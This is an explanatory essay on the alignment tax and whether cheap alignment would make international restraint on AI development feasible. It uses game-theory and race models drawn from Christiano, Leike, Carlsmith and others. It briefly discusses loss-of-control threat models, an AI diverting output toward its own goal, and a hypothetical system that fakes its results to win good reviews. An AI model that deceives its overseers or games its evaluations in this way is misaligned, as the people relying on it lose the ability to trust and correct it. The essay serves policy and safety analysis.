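# Whether cheap AI alignment would make international restraint feasible

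## What are the alignment tax and international restraint?

The alignment tax, which some writers call the safety tax, is the performance, money or time that developers give up to ensure an AI system pursues the goals they intend, compared with the best system that does the same work without that assurance. International restraint on AI means that states, or companies in different states, hold back from building or releasing certain systems on the understanding that their rivals will too. One argument in AI governance is that if the alignment tax is small, a rule that permits only aligned systems takes little away from anyone who obeys it, so even rivals who distrust each other might agree to it. How widely this argument applies depends on which of the three losses is small and on exactly what the rule restricts.

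### Alignment and loss of control

Developers train modern AI models on examples and rewards rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what a model will do in situations that the training did not cover. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in that place.

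Alignment is the effort to prevent that kind of mismatch. Paul Christiano, who ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, uses the word narrowly. In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), he calls a system aligned if it is trying to do what people want, however competent it is at doing so. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned in this sense, even if the employer prefers oranges. Other researchers use the word more broadly. *‘AI Alignment’ Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three concepts of alignment and argues that a measure can advance one while setting back another. To adopt a rule that only aligned systems may be built, the parties would have to agree on one sense of the word and on a test for it.

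Supporters of such a rule worry most about loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that severe enough disruption could make people lose control without any machine gaining it. Alignment bears most directly on a narrower case, in which AI systems pursue goals that their developers did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop them. Experts disagree about how likely this is, with some thinking it implausible and others taking even human extinction seriously. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require systems capable of undermining human control, a propensity in those systems to do so, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Alignment addresses the propensity, but it does not reduce the capability or stop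 a person from deliberately instructing a system to escape oversight.

### The alignment tax

The "alignment tax" entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much early writing on AI risk appeared, describes two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, which leaves a choice between an unaligned system and none. The entry puts the likely tax somewhere between these extremes. A rule to build only aligned systems would require almost nothing of developers if there were no tax, but would amount to a ban on AI if the tax were at its maximum.

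In between, the kind of tax matters. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, separates lost performance, extra development work and delay before deployment. His examples come from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. They are old now, so they illustrate the kinds of tax but not their present size.

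A performance tax is a loss of ability on some task. The first version of InstructGPT scored worse than the original model on some standard tests of question answering and translation, though OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. Leike proposes converting such losses into computing power: how much more computation does the aligned model need, when it is in use, to get back to the unaligned model's score? If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, it needs twice the computation, a tax of 100 per cent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the computation, which makes a tax of 30 per cent. (Leike gives 40 per cent for this case, because he counts all four answers as extra when the unaligned model would also have needed one.)

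The development tax is the cost of making the system aligned: researchers' time, computing power for the additional training, and pay for the people who judge the model's answers. Leike offers a rough guess that InstructGPT cost between 5 and 20 per cent of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that expense did not depend on the model's size, so it would be a smaller share of the budget for a larger model.

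The time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a capable model and having one that is aligned well enough to release. Staff must collect example requests and good answers, train the model on them, gather human comparisons of its outputs, train it again on those and test the result. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By late 2022, Leike thought three months would produce a fairly good model, since the team could reuse its data and code. But he warned against extrapolating from this improvement, because at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models, and refining the existing procedure doesn't shorten the search for a new one.

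Two years earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, had made a similar division. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) considers how an aligned system would compare with its rivals in performance, cost and date of arrival, and points out that different contests reward different things. In one of his scenarios, the first system to pass a certain threshold improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price but arrives 100 days later would lose. If AI instead spread through the economy over decades, the price would matter but a 100-day delay hardly would. So an alignment tax can be low in money and still be ruinous if the parties believe they are racing to be first.

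Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI risk, described the alignment tax before it had that name, in *aligning adds time* (2017). He argued that a careful project, hurrying where it safely could, would normally need at least 50 per cent more time than one that cut every corner with the same ideas and computing power, or two more years if that was less. He had no measurements and relied on examples from other kinds of engineering, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. The earliest use of the phrase in Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* dates from August 2019, when Christiano gave the talk that he published the following year as *Current work in AI alignment*. He credited the idea to Yudkowsky. By 2021 and 2022, papers on language models were using the term, mostly to mean lost performance.

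Christiano divided the possible responses to the alignment tax into two kinds. One is to reduce the tax, either by favouring types of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the types that developers already use. The other is to get people to pay it. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, divides this second response further in its entry on the term. Advocates can persuade single actors to pay the tax, or they can help groups coordinate so that everyone pays it together. International restraint is a form of coordination. The claim that cheap alignment would make restraint feasible is therefore a claim that reducing the tax makes it easier to get groups to pay it together.

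The tax covers only part of what can go wrong with AI. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, noted this in his summary of Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), which outlines the field and applies the tax only to alignment. The outline lists making AI systems competent and coping with their effects on society separately, so both would still need work even if the tax were zero.

### Restraint on method and restraint on pace

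Proposals for restraint ask for one of two things, which people often confuse. Restraint on method is a rule that only aligned systems may be built or deployed. Developers who meet that standard may go as fast as they like. Restraint on pace slows or pauses the growth of AI capabilities, whatever method developers use, for example by limiting the computing power used to train a model.

Restraint on either method or pace can rest on a promise, a national law or a treaty. A company voluntarily restrains its method when it promises not to release a model that fails its own alignment tests, and its pace when it postpones a training run until its safety staff catch up. It can withdraw either promise when a competitor pulls ahead. A legislature can remove that temptation among domestic companies by requiring proof of alignment before release or by capping the size of training runs, but its law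 usually does not bind developers abroad. Under a treaty, governments would agree to impose the same standard or ceiling on their own developers, and each would want a way to check on the others. In February 2026 most practice was still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out the precautions a developer will take if its models reach certain levels of capability. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into law.

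Cheap alignment affects the two kinds of restraint differently. Suppose everyone knows an alignment method that adds 2 per cent to the cost of a system. A party that obeys a restraint on method then pays that extra 2 per cent. Under a restraint on pace, a party gives up whatever it could have done with the more powerful systems it agreed not to build, and the 2 per cent barely affects the size of that loss.

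Suppose an alignment method will have a tax of only 2 per cent but will take eighteen months to find, while developers could build the dangerous kind of system in six months. For the year in between, a rule that permits only aligned systems would block all new systems of that kind. Developers who follow the rule would in effect be pausing, and any who break it would gain up to a year's lead. The low eventual tax does little to reduce what developers give up by waiting. Leike similarly writes that if alignment research cannot keep up with capabilities, AI progress would have to slow down or pause, which he expects to be a very hard coordination problem.

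Nobody yet knows how often the wait would recur. Leike considers two possibilities. Researchers may find an alignment solution that keeps working however capable systems become, in which case humanity pays for the search only once, or each new generation of systems may need new alignment work. A single pause might be enough in the first case. In the second, a restraint on method could become a restraint on pace again with every generation, and the parties would have to maintain their agreement each time.

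### Equilibrium, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Whether rivals will keep an agreement is a standard question in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two fishing crews that share a lake must each decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hold back and take a modest catch this season or to overfish. The table shows one crew's earnings, in thousands, and the other crew faces the same figures.

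| This crew's choice | The other crew holds back | The other crew overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Overfish, when villagers buy from anyone | 4 | 1 |
| Overfish, when villagers shun a crew that overfishes alone | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, villagers buy from anyone. If the other crew holds back, a crew earns 4 by overfishing instead of 3. If the other crew overfishes, it earns 1 instead of 0. Overfishing earns more either way, so both crews do it and earn 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each earn if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome is an equilibrium, which means that neither crew can do better by changing only its own choice.

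Now suppose the villagers shun a crew that overfishes while the other holds back, so the lone overfisher earns 2. Each crew then does better by holding back if the other holds back, but still does better by overfishing if the other overfishes. The game has become a stag hunt, named after an old story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both crews hold back and one in which both overfish, and the crews may end up in either.

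Trust can make holding back the better choice in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where a crew earns more by overfishing even if it is certain that the other crew will hold back. In the stag hunt, if *p* is the chance that the other crew holds back, then holding back earns 3*p* on average and overfishing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. A harsher boycott that cut the lone overfisher's earnings to 1 would lower this threshold to one third.

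Both calculations assume a single season. When crews meet on the lake every year, if one overfishes, the other can retaliate the next summer. That threat can sustain restraint even with the earnings of the prisoner's dilemma, provided each crew can see what the other has caught and cares enough about future years.

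## Why would a low alignment tax make restraint easier?

Whether the fishing crews held back depended on how much one crew could gain by overfishing while the others held back. A developer that breaks a rule against building unaligned systems gains roughly the alignment tax it avoids, so a smaller tax should make the rule easier to keep. Christiano developed this idea in a 2015 essay on Arbital, *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*. He calls solutions technical if they make safe systems cheaper or more effective, and social if they keep people from using unsafe ones. Progress on either side can make up for weakness on the other. A society that coordinated badly would still escape the most serious risks if safe systems were as cheap and effective as any others, as would a society that could stop all investment in unsafe systems, however inferior its safe ones were. Christiano thinks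 a solution will need some of both, so he asks how good the technical part must be before the social part becomes manageable.

### Measuring the gap

Christiano measures a system's efficiency by comparing its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task. If the cheapest system does a job for $90 and a safe one does it for $100, the safe one is 90 per cent efficient. He would call this a 10 per cent gap, but the alignment tax is 11 per cent, because the extra $10 is 11 per cent of $90. At 10 per cent efficiency, the safe system costs ten times as much as the cheapest one, so the tax is 900 per cent.

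Human oversight can widen the gap over time as the AI's own work gets cheaper. A human check that adds $1 to each task raises the cost by 10 per cent when the AI's work costs $10, but by 1,000 per cent when it costs ten cents. Christiano concludes that in the long run an efficient system can involve almost no human labour. In a 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger also warns of the rising cost of keeping a human in the loop.

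In the essay, safety is the share of a system's output that the user can expect to keep. A trading program that earns $100 but diverts $20 towards a goal of its own has a safety of 80 per cent. Many forecasters expect advanced AI to be either almost entirely safe or almost entirely unsafe. For them, 80 per cent can mean a four-in-five chance that the user keeps control of everything.

Employers face a similar trade-off when they pay a salesperson a larger commission, which may raise sales but leaves the employer a smaller share of each one. In Christiano's simple model of AI, a system's output rises in proportion to its efficiency, and the user keeps a share equal to its safety. An unsafe system with full efficiency and 80 per cent safety leaves the user with 80 units of output out of a possible 100. A perfectly safe system with 90 per cent efficiency leaves 90, so even a selfish user would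 choose it. But a safe system with 10 per cent efficiency leaves only 10, so a selfish user would risk using the unsafe one. A selfish user would also choose the unsafe system if they were sure of keeping 99 units from it, even if the safe one would leave 90.

Greed is the main reason the essay gives for choosing an unsafe system, but there are others. Some people might share the system's goals or value the spread of intelligence for its own sake. Others might accept a subsidy from someone with those views. A lower tax would do less to change these people's minds. Christiano calls his model crude and warns against conclusions that depend heavily on its details.

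### How a gap compounds

The size of the gap between safe and unsafe systems matters so much because owners can reinvest what their systems earn. If unsafe systems earn more, the resources behind them grow faster, and people who insist on safe ones control a shrinking share of the world. According to Christiano, a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply the relative influence of unsafe investment by between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. The lower figure compares unsafe investment with average economic growth, and the higher one compares it with the return on other investments.

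Christiano does not state the growth rates behind this range, so the ones below are a reconstruction. Suppose ordinary resources grow by 4 per cent a year, about the rate he gave for the world economy in the middle of the twentieth century in a later interview with the AI safety podcaster Daniel Filan. Tenfold faster growth is then 40 per cent a year, which multiplies resources by about 29 in a decade, close to Christiano's figure of 30. If ordinary investments return 10 per cent a year, tenfold faster growth doubles the unsafe holdings every year and multiplies them by 1,024 in a decade, close to his figure of 1,000.

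These figures slightly overstate the shift in influence because safe holdings also grow. At 4 per cent a year, safe holdings reach about 1.5 times their original size in a decade, and at 10 per cent about 2.6 times. Dividing the growth of unsafe holdings by these amounts gives their growth relative to safe ones, about 20 times in the slower economy and 395 times in the faster one. The table shows the same ratio for smaller advantages.

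| Growth rate of unsafe holdings | Ratio after ten years if safe holdings grow 4% a year | Ratio after ten years if safe holdings grow 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% faster (4.4% or 11% a year) | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Twice as fast (8% or 20% a year) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Ten times as fast (40% or 100% a year) | 20 | 395 |

Suppose a ban on unsafe systems misses only 1 per cent of all investment. If those systems have a tenfold advantage, that share grows in ten years to about 16 per cent in the slower economy and 80 per cent in the faster one. If their advantage is 10 per cent, it stays at about 1 per cent in both. Inspectors can therefore miss some offenders and still have decades to find them when the advantage is small, but they must catch nearly everyone almost at once when it is tenfold. A larger advantage also leaves less time to coordinate, makes cheating more attractive, and raises both the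 level of compliance society needs and the damage if compliance falls short.

A small gap has little effect over a decade only if growth stays near its present pace. In the interview with Filan, Christiano used 100 per cent a year as a rough rate at which the work that AI systems can do might grow. If all safe holdings grew that fast and unsafe ones grew at 110 per cent, the ratio between them would rise by 63 per cent in a decade instead of 4 or 9. The ratio would double in about 14 years, compared with about 180 years for the same 10 per cent advantage at a base rate of 4 per cent. Kokotajlo similarly points out that minor differences in cost and performance can outweigh luck if a contest lasts long enough. A gap that society can ignore for ten years may still need a remedy eventually, and sooner if AI speeds up the whole economy.

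### Christiano's thresholds

Christiano thinks society has a good chance of handling a 10 per cent gap between safe and unsafe systems, but probably can't handle a tenfold one. He gives these as judgements and does not derive them from the growth figures. He doesn't say in the essay whether he thinks society could handle a gap of intermediate size, such as a twofold one.

He explains that a small gap needs little coordination, and some of it might happen informally. Researchers and engineers generally prefer to work on projects they think benefit people, so recruiting would be somewhat harder for unsafe projects, and safe methods would receive more attention and improve faster. He expects this informal coordination to be enough for small gaps but is unsure about large ones.

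If safe AI costs only modestly more than unsafe AI, Christiano thinks legal restrictions in the most efficient jurisdictions might be enough to close the gap, without an international agreement. Suppose a safe system costs $100 to run in the countries with the best chips, power supply and engineers, and an unsafe one costs $90. If those countries ban the unsafe system and its developer moves abroad, where everything costs 15 per cent more, running it will cost $103.50. The ban removes the unsafe system's advantage even if other countries do nothing. But if the unsafe system had cost $10, moving would have raised its cost to only $11.50, still far below the safe system's $100. Christiano would be surprised if international politics could hold back systems many times more efficient than the safe alternatives, and he compares the task to nuclear disarmament.

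This shortcut works only if a few countries have a real cost advantage and agree with each other. If two of those countries are rivals, each still needs to know that the other will enforce the ban, so restraint again depends on international coordination.

Based on these thresholds, Christiano argues that technical research would do more good by raising the efficiency of safe systems from 10 to 90 per cent than from 1 to 10 per cent, because society probably couldn't cope with the gap that remained at 10 per cent. He considers going from 90 to 100 per cent less important, because social measures have a good chance of covering the rest. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), he wrote that solving AI control would only delay the need for global coordination, though he still considered it valuable.

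### A race to a finish line

The compounding example describes an economic contest with no end. In a race to be first, the leader can align its AI and still win only if the alignment tax is smaller than its head start.

Suppose the leading developer needs 18 months at full speed and its rival is six months behind, so the rival will finish in month 24. An alignment method that slows the leader's research by 25 per cent stretches its 18 months to 18 / 0.75 = 24, which uses up the entire lead. The leader stays ahead with any smaller tax. At 10 per cent, it finishes in month 20, four months ahead.

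With a lead of only one month, the leader loses the race under the same 10 per cent tax, since it still finishes in month 20 but the rival now finishes in month 19. The largest tax that would not put the leader behind is its lead divided by the rival's finishing time, which here is 1/19, or about 5 per cent. With a two-week lead, the limit is less than 3 per cent. It would be lower still if the rival copied the leader's methods or stole its model, because the rival would then finish sooner.

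If both developers accept the 10 per cent tax, the leader, with its six-month head start, finishes in month 20 and the rival in month 26.7. Both finish later than they would without the tax, but in the same order. A restraint on method can therefore be a small burden on both sides if they adopt it together and neither cheats, even when it would be dangerous for either to adopt alone.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, applied a similar test in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He asks whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a given training method without losing that lead, and calls this training competitiveness. He separately considers performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method that fails either test may be safe but do little to reduce the danger from everyone else's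 systems.

In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Hubinger describes a method that might pass the first test and fail the second. In this method, which he calls microscope AI, researchers train a model to predict data, study what it has learned, and let people act on that knowledge. Developers already know how to train such models well. Hubinger suggests that better-informed people might be enough for a chief executive's long-term decisions, but perhaps not for a factory that needs very fast responses. A rule that allowed only microscope AI might therefore cost a consulting firm little but a manufacturer a great deal. The average tax across an economy could be low even if it was high for some of the parties that had to accept the rule.

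Hubinger's paper supports part of Christiano's argument by giving a separate reason to think that a leader can use a safe method if its alignment tax is low enough. This support is not wholly independent, since Hubinger thanks Christiano for comments on the paper. He says much less about treaties, and his comparison leaves out proposals that rely on global coordination not to build advanced AI.

*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* also links safety to the size of the lead. In its economic model, developers tend to provide more safety when one of them can produce performance much more cheaply than the others, and less when they are evenly matched. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that a developer with a lead can slow down for safety without falling behind, but only for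 as long as the lead lasts. He calls this "burning a lead". If everyone races to obtain a lead that they can later use for safety, nobody may have much of a lead to use.

Christiano considered an even faster race in a postscript to the Arbital essay. If AI went from unimportant to far beyond human ability within days or weeks, its first developer might be able to take over the world before anyone else caught up. Making that developer's system ten times less efficient might then lengthen the takeover from one week to ten, which would matter only if a competitor was close behind. He thought this scenario unlikely, but it shows that a developer with a long enough lead can accept even a tenfold tax, although a 10 per cent tax can be too much when the lead is short, as in the earlier example.

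### What the argument takes for granted

A low alignment tax would lead to restraint only if four conditions hold. The parties must fear the harm from unaligned AI, the tax must be what stops them from acting on that fear, they must all have access to the safe method, and someone must be able to police the small remaining temptation not to use it. Christiano's essay argues mainly for the last condition and mostly assumes the others.

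The essay expects informal coordination only if and when its benefits become clear. In his interview with Filan, Christiano gave reasons to doubt that they will. He imagines a system that aims only for good performance reviews and fakes its results for one week. Its owner notices the following week and starts to judge it over a longer period, and the faking stops. But the system may still aim only for good reviews, and any remaining failure will be of a kind that nobody has seen before. Successful repairs can therefore reassure people while the underlying problem persists. When a warning offers no remedy, people may also reply that somebody worse will build the system anyway.

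Christiano thinks society has a reasonably good chance of acting when a problem has an easy solution, because people then know what to ask for. A cheap and well-understood alignment method would therefore help advocates by making the rule easier to follow and giving them a specific request to make instead of a general warning.

A low alignment tax would not persuade a party that sees no danger. Carlsmith notes that such a party may rush ahead whatever others do, and may not want an agreement under which everyone slows down. He is writing about limits on the pace of development, which a sceptic would find much harder to accept than a low-cost limit on methods. A government that thinks the risk is imaginary might still accept a 2 per cent cost in exchange for trade or access to chips. But it would be complying only to get those benefits, and would probably stop if they ended.

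One argument that a low alignment tax would make restraint easier is that those who pay for safety receive only some of its benefit. Krueger calls safety a common good and argues that developers lack a proper incentive to invest enough in it when the danger is human extinction. For example, suppose alignment costs a self-interested developer $100 million, and the developer expects to suffer only 1 per cent of any harm. It will pay only if the work prevents at least $10 billion of expected harm to the world. Cutting the cost to $10 million lowers that threshold to $1 billion. A lower tax therefore makes alignment worthwhile at a lower level of risk, although a self-interested developer will still do too little.

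Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), she observes that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all lead major AI companies and have all said that AI poses a huge risk. She asks what exactly would prevent them from arranging a mutual pause if they decided together that they wanted one, and whether anyone has seriously tried to win over China's leader. Her questions suggest that the main obstacle may be a lack of effort. If so, a lower alignment tax would remove only a lesser obstacle. But she is asking about a pause, and the alignment tax has little effect on what the parties to it would give up. She also raises the problem of verification without solving it.

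An earlier AI Impacts essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, questions the priority that many researchers give to technical work. It argues that people in AI safety are eager to make enormous efforts on enormous technical problems, yet treat the difficulty of slowing AI down as a reason not to try. The essay finds it far from obvious that slowing down is much harder than designing safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone builds dangerous ones. Christiano's advice to aim for 90 per cent efficiency rests partly on his doubts about strong social measures. If he is too pessimistic about them, society could cope with a larger efficiency gap than he expects, and restraint would depend less on cheap alignment.

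One company or country may discover how to build aligned systems before others do. Christiano's definition of efficiency doesn't account for this, because it compares systems that "we" can build with available technology, as though everyone had the same knowledge. If the discoverer's alignment tax is 10 per cent and its rivals don't know how to build an aligned system, a rule that permits only aligned systems is a small burden for the discoverer and a complete ban for everyone else. The rivals would have good reason to see the proposal as a way to keep them out.

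The discoverer could share the method, and offering to do so might help persuade rivals to accept restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a technology race in which a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader gives it other technical discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two falls within certain limits. The result concerns technology in general and does not show that a leader would share an alignment method. A leader might refuse if the method also revealed how to make systems more capable, because sharing it would give away part of its lead.

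The argument is strongest on enforcement, at least for a slow economic contest, because a small temptation to cheat is easier to police. When the gap is small, a few undetected violations do little damage, as the compounding figures show, and a modest rise in costs can remove the reason to cheat, as in the example of the developer that moves abroad. In a close race, however, a single successful violation may decide the outcome. A rival that is one month behind and secretly avoids a 10 per cent slowdown finishes first, and a penalty imposed afterwards may come too late to matter.

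The essay also does not explain how a regulator would tell a safe system from an unsafe one. Cheap alignment could even make that harder, because a large difference in cost or performance helps reveal which systems are unsafe. If a safe system needs ten times the computing power of an unsafe one, a developer that gets the same results with a tenth of the usual power will attract suspicion. If the gap is only 10 per cent, ordinary differences between engineering teams could hide the violation.

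## How does the size of the tax change rivals' incentives?

A lower tax makes cheating less profitable but harder to notice, and a simple compliance condition shows how the two effects compare. A self-interested party obeys a rule to build only aligned systems if

gain from skipping alignment ≤ (chance of detection × penalty) + added risk to itself.

A party that skips alignment gains by avoiding the alignment tax, but it also expects to suffer some harm from its own unaligned system.

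In a simple example, a country's position in AI is worth 100 to it, the penalty for being caught cheating is 40, and the country ignores the risk from its own system. If alignment reduces the value of that position by 10 per cent, the country gains 10 by cheating, so it obeys when the chance of detection is at least 10/40, or 25 per cent. If the reduction is 40 per cent, it obeys only if detection is certain. Above 40 per cent, monitoring cannot make the country obey, because it would lose more by obeying than by being punished.

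These figures assume that an offender is penalized but keeps what it gained. The table also shows two variations. In the first, inspectors confiscate the gain as well. In the second, the offender keeps the gain, but skipping alignment raises its chance of losing the whole position by five percentage points, which is an expected loss of 5.

| Alignment tax | Detection needed if the offender keeps the gain | Detection needed if it forfeits the gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain but risks its own position |
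|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | 11% | none |
| 10% | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 40% | 100% | 50% | 87.5% |
| 60% | impossible | 60% | impossible |

In the first case, the detection rate needed to enforce the rule falls in proportion to the tax. Cutting the tax from 40 to 10 per cent therefore makes the rule easier to enforce, unless it also reduces the detection rate by more than three-quarters. Inspectors who caught 60 per cent of offenders under the higher tax could not enforce the rule, but under the lower tax they could do so by catching 25 per cent. Catching 20 per cent would still be too few.

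Under a restraint on pace, the gain from cheating is the value of a secret head start. If that is worth 60, a penalty of 40 cannot deter cheating, however small the alignment tax is. A penalty can also fail under a restraint on method if the race is close, because avoiding even a small tax may win the whole prize. The gain from cheating then depends on what the rival does, so deterrence has to be modelled as a game.

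### Two countries deciding whether to rush

Carlsmith imagines a country that must decide whether to rush to build superintelligence. It believes the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if it rushes alone, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither does. He doesn't put numbers on how much the country values each outcome in which people survive, so suppose it values extinction at 0, its own victory at 1 and its rival's victory at *v*, which is between 0 and 1. If neither rushes, the two share the result, which the country values at the midpoint, (1 + *v*)/2.

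If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 on average, and holding back is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2, or 0.45 + 0.45*v*. Holding back is at least as good when *v* is at least 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11, so the country only has to think a world led by its rival is about a ninth as good as one it leads itself.

If the rival rushes, holding back is worth 0.4*v*. Carlsmith leaves open what happens if both rush. If the two countries are equally likely to win, and the winner's system alone determines the risk, rushing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4*v* = 0.25 + 0.2*v*. That is more than 0.4*v* for every *v* up to 1, so the country rushes too.

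When both countries see the situation this way, they are in a stag hunt if *v* is above 0.11 and a prisoner's dilemma if it is below. Even in a stag hunt, a country should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. At *v* = 0.5, it needs to think there is at least a 46 per cent chance that its rival will hold back, and at *v* = 0.2, at least an 84 per cent chance. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will rush has a reason to rush, which gives the rival the same reason.

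He also points out that restraint could be the only equilibrium if a second rush adds danger. Suppose both countries build the system, the two systems can fail independently, and either failure kills everyone. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. If its rival rushes, a country gets 0.1 × (1 + *v*) from joining and 0.4*v* from holding back, so it would hold back whenever *v* is above one third.

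False beliefs can remove the basis for cooperation. A government that believes the risk is 5 per cent however fast anyone goes expects 0.95 from rushing alone and 0.475 × (1 + *v*) from mutual restraint. It rushes for any *v* below 1, so it is not in a stag hunt. If it also thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race, it expects 0.95 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*) when both rush, which is also better than mutual restraint. It then sees nothing to gain from an agreement, so it is not in a prisoner's dilemma either. A country that understands the danger may still rush if it believes, rightly or wrongly, that its rival thinks this way.

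### Adding the alignment tax to the game

The countries in Carlsmith's example choose how fast to go, so the example has no alignment tax. It can be adapted to represent a restraint on method by having both countries develop at full speed and choose only whether to align their systems. An aligned system carries a 10 per cent risk, while the risks of unaligned systems stay at 50 and 60 per cent. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips alignment, it wins with probability *w*, which rises with the tax.

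Even a country that regards its rival's victory as no better than extinction (*v* = 0) may choose alignment. If its rival aligns, aligning is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and skipping is worth 0.5*w*, so it aligns unless *w*, its chance of winning by skipping, is above 90 per cent. If its rival skips, aligning is worth 0.9 × (1 − *w*) and skipping is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so it aligns if *w* is below about 72 per cent. A small enough tax therefore makes alignment the better choice whatever the rival does. If *w* is between about 72 and 90 per cent, the countries are in a stag hunt, and if it is higher, they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

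A given tax raises *w* most when progress is predictable and the race is close, as in the earlier example of a short lead. If progress is hard to predict, a 10 per cent slowdown may barely change the odds of winning.

Cheap alignment has the opposite effect on restraint on pace. Suppose it cuts the risk of rushing alone from 50 to 20 per cent but leaves the risk at 10 per cent if neither country rushes. Rushing against a rival that holds back is then worth 0.8, and the country will hold back only if *v* is at least 0.78, up from 0.11. This is a case of risk compensation, though a pause is also less necessary when rushing is less dangerous.

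### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early formal model of the temptation to skip safety work. It assumes that the first AI will be very powerful and that several teams are racing to build it, each able to improve its chances by skimping on safety. Each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to what the others do. Additional teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially if success depends more on taking risks than on skill. A low alignment tax should help here, because teams would gain less by skimping on safety and skill would matter more to who wins.

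*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) treats the money spent on safety and the time it takes separately. In its basic model, two developers race through a series of rounds towards a large prize. A careful developer pays a cost *c* in every round. A careless one avoids that cost and works *s* times as fast, so if *s* = 1.5, skipping safety makes it 50 per cent faster. In each round, the two share an income *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish takes the prize, or they split it if they finish together.

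A developer that is careless throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. It may also get caught in any round and lose that round's income. Developers choose among three strategies: always being safe, never being safe, or starting safe and then doing whatever the opponent did in the previous round. They tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more, rather than working out the best one in advance.

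When the prize is close and far larger than the income from each round, two thresholds divide the results:

- If *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, developers earn more on average when all of them are safe than when all are unsafe.
- If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe behaviour also tends to spread.

The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful opponent and none against a careless one. A careless developer gets all of it against a careful opponent and half against a careless one. Added across both opponents, the careless developer's share is three times as large, before allowing for speed and disaster. Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, where developers would do better if everyone were safe but unsafe behaviour spreads anyway. The table applies their formulas to smaller speed advantages.

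| Speed gained by skipping safety | Disaster risk above which universal safety pays developers more | Disaster risk above which safe behaviour spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 78% |
| 10% | 9% | 70% |
| 1% | 1% | 67% |

Reducing the time tax almost to zero helps little. Safe behaviour spreads at a somewhat lower risk, but the dilemma zone gets wider. Even a tiny speed advantage wins the whole prize in this model, so *w* is in effect 100 per cent for any tax above zero. A smaller tax should make more difference in a real race that involves some luck.

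Neither the cost *c* nor the chance of getting caught appears in either threshold, because one round's savings or income is trivial beside the prize. In the compliance condition, the penalty is one round's income and the gain is the prize, so catching more offenders achieves almost nothing unless they also risk losing the prize. Competition makes matters worse. With five developers and a 50 per cent speed advantage, safe behaviour spreads only when the risk of disaster is above 94 per cent.

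The money cost matters when the prize is so distant that developers care mainly about current income. If nobody catches careless developers, starting safe and then copying the opponent does better than never being safe when *p* is above *c*/*b*, the cost of safety divided by the income per round. With an income of 4 per round, cutting the cost of safety from 1 to 0.2 lowers this threshold from 25 to 5 per cent. Monitoring also lowers it. At the original cost of 1, a 50 per cent chance of getting caught in each round brings the threshold down to about 17 per cent.

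Han and colleagues also find cases in this slower race where developers act safely although they would earn more by taking risks, and they recommend encouraging risk there. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out people outside the race. Those people would bear most of the harm from a loss of control, so the recommendation does not apply to that danger.

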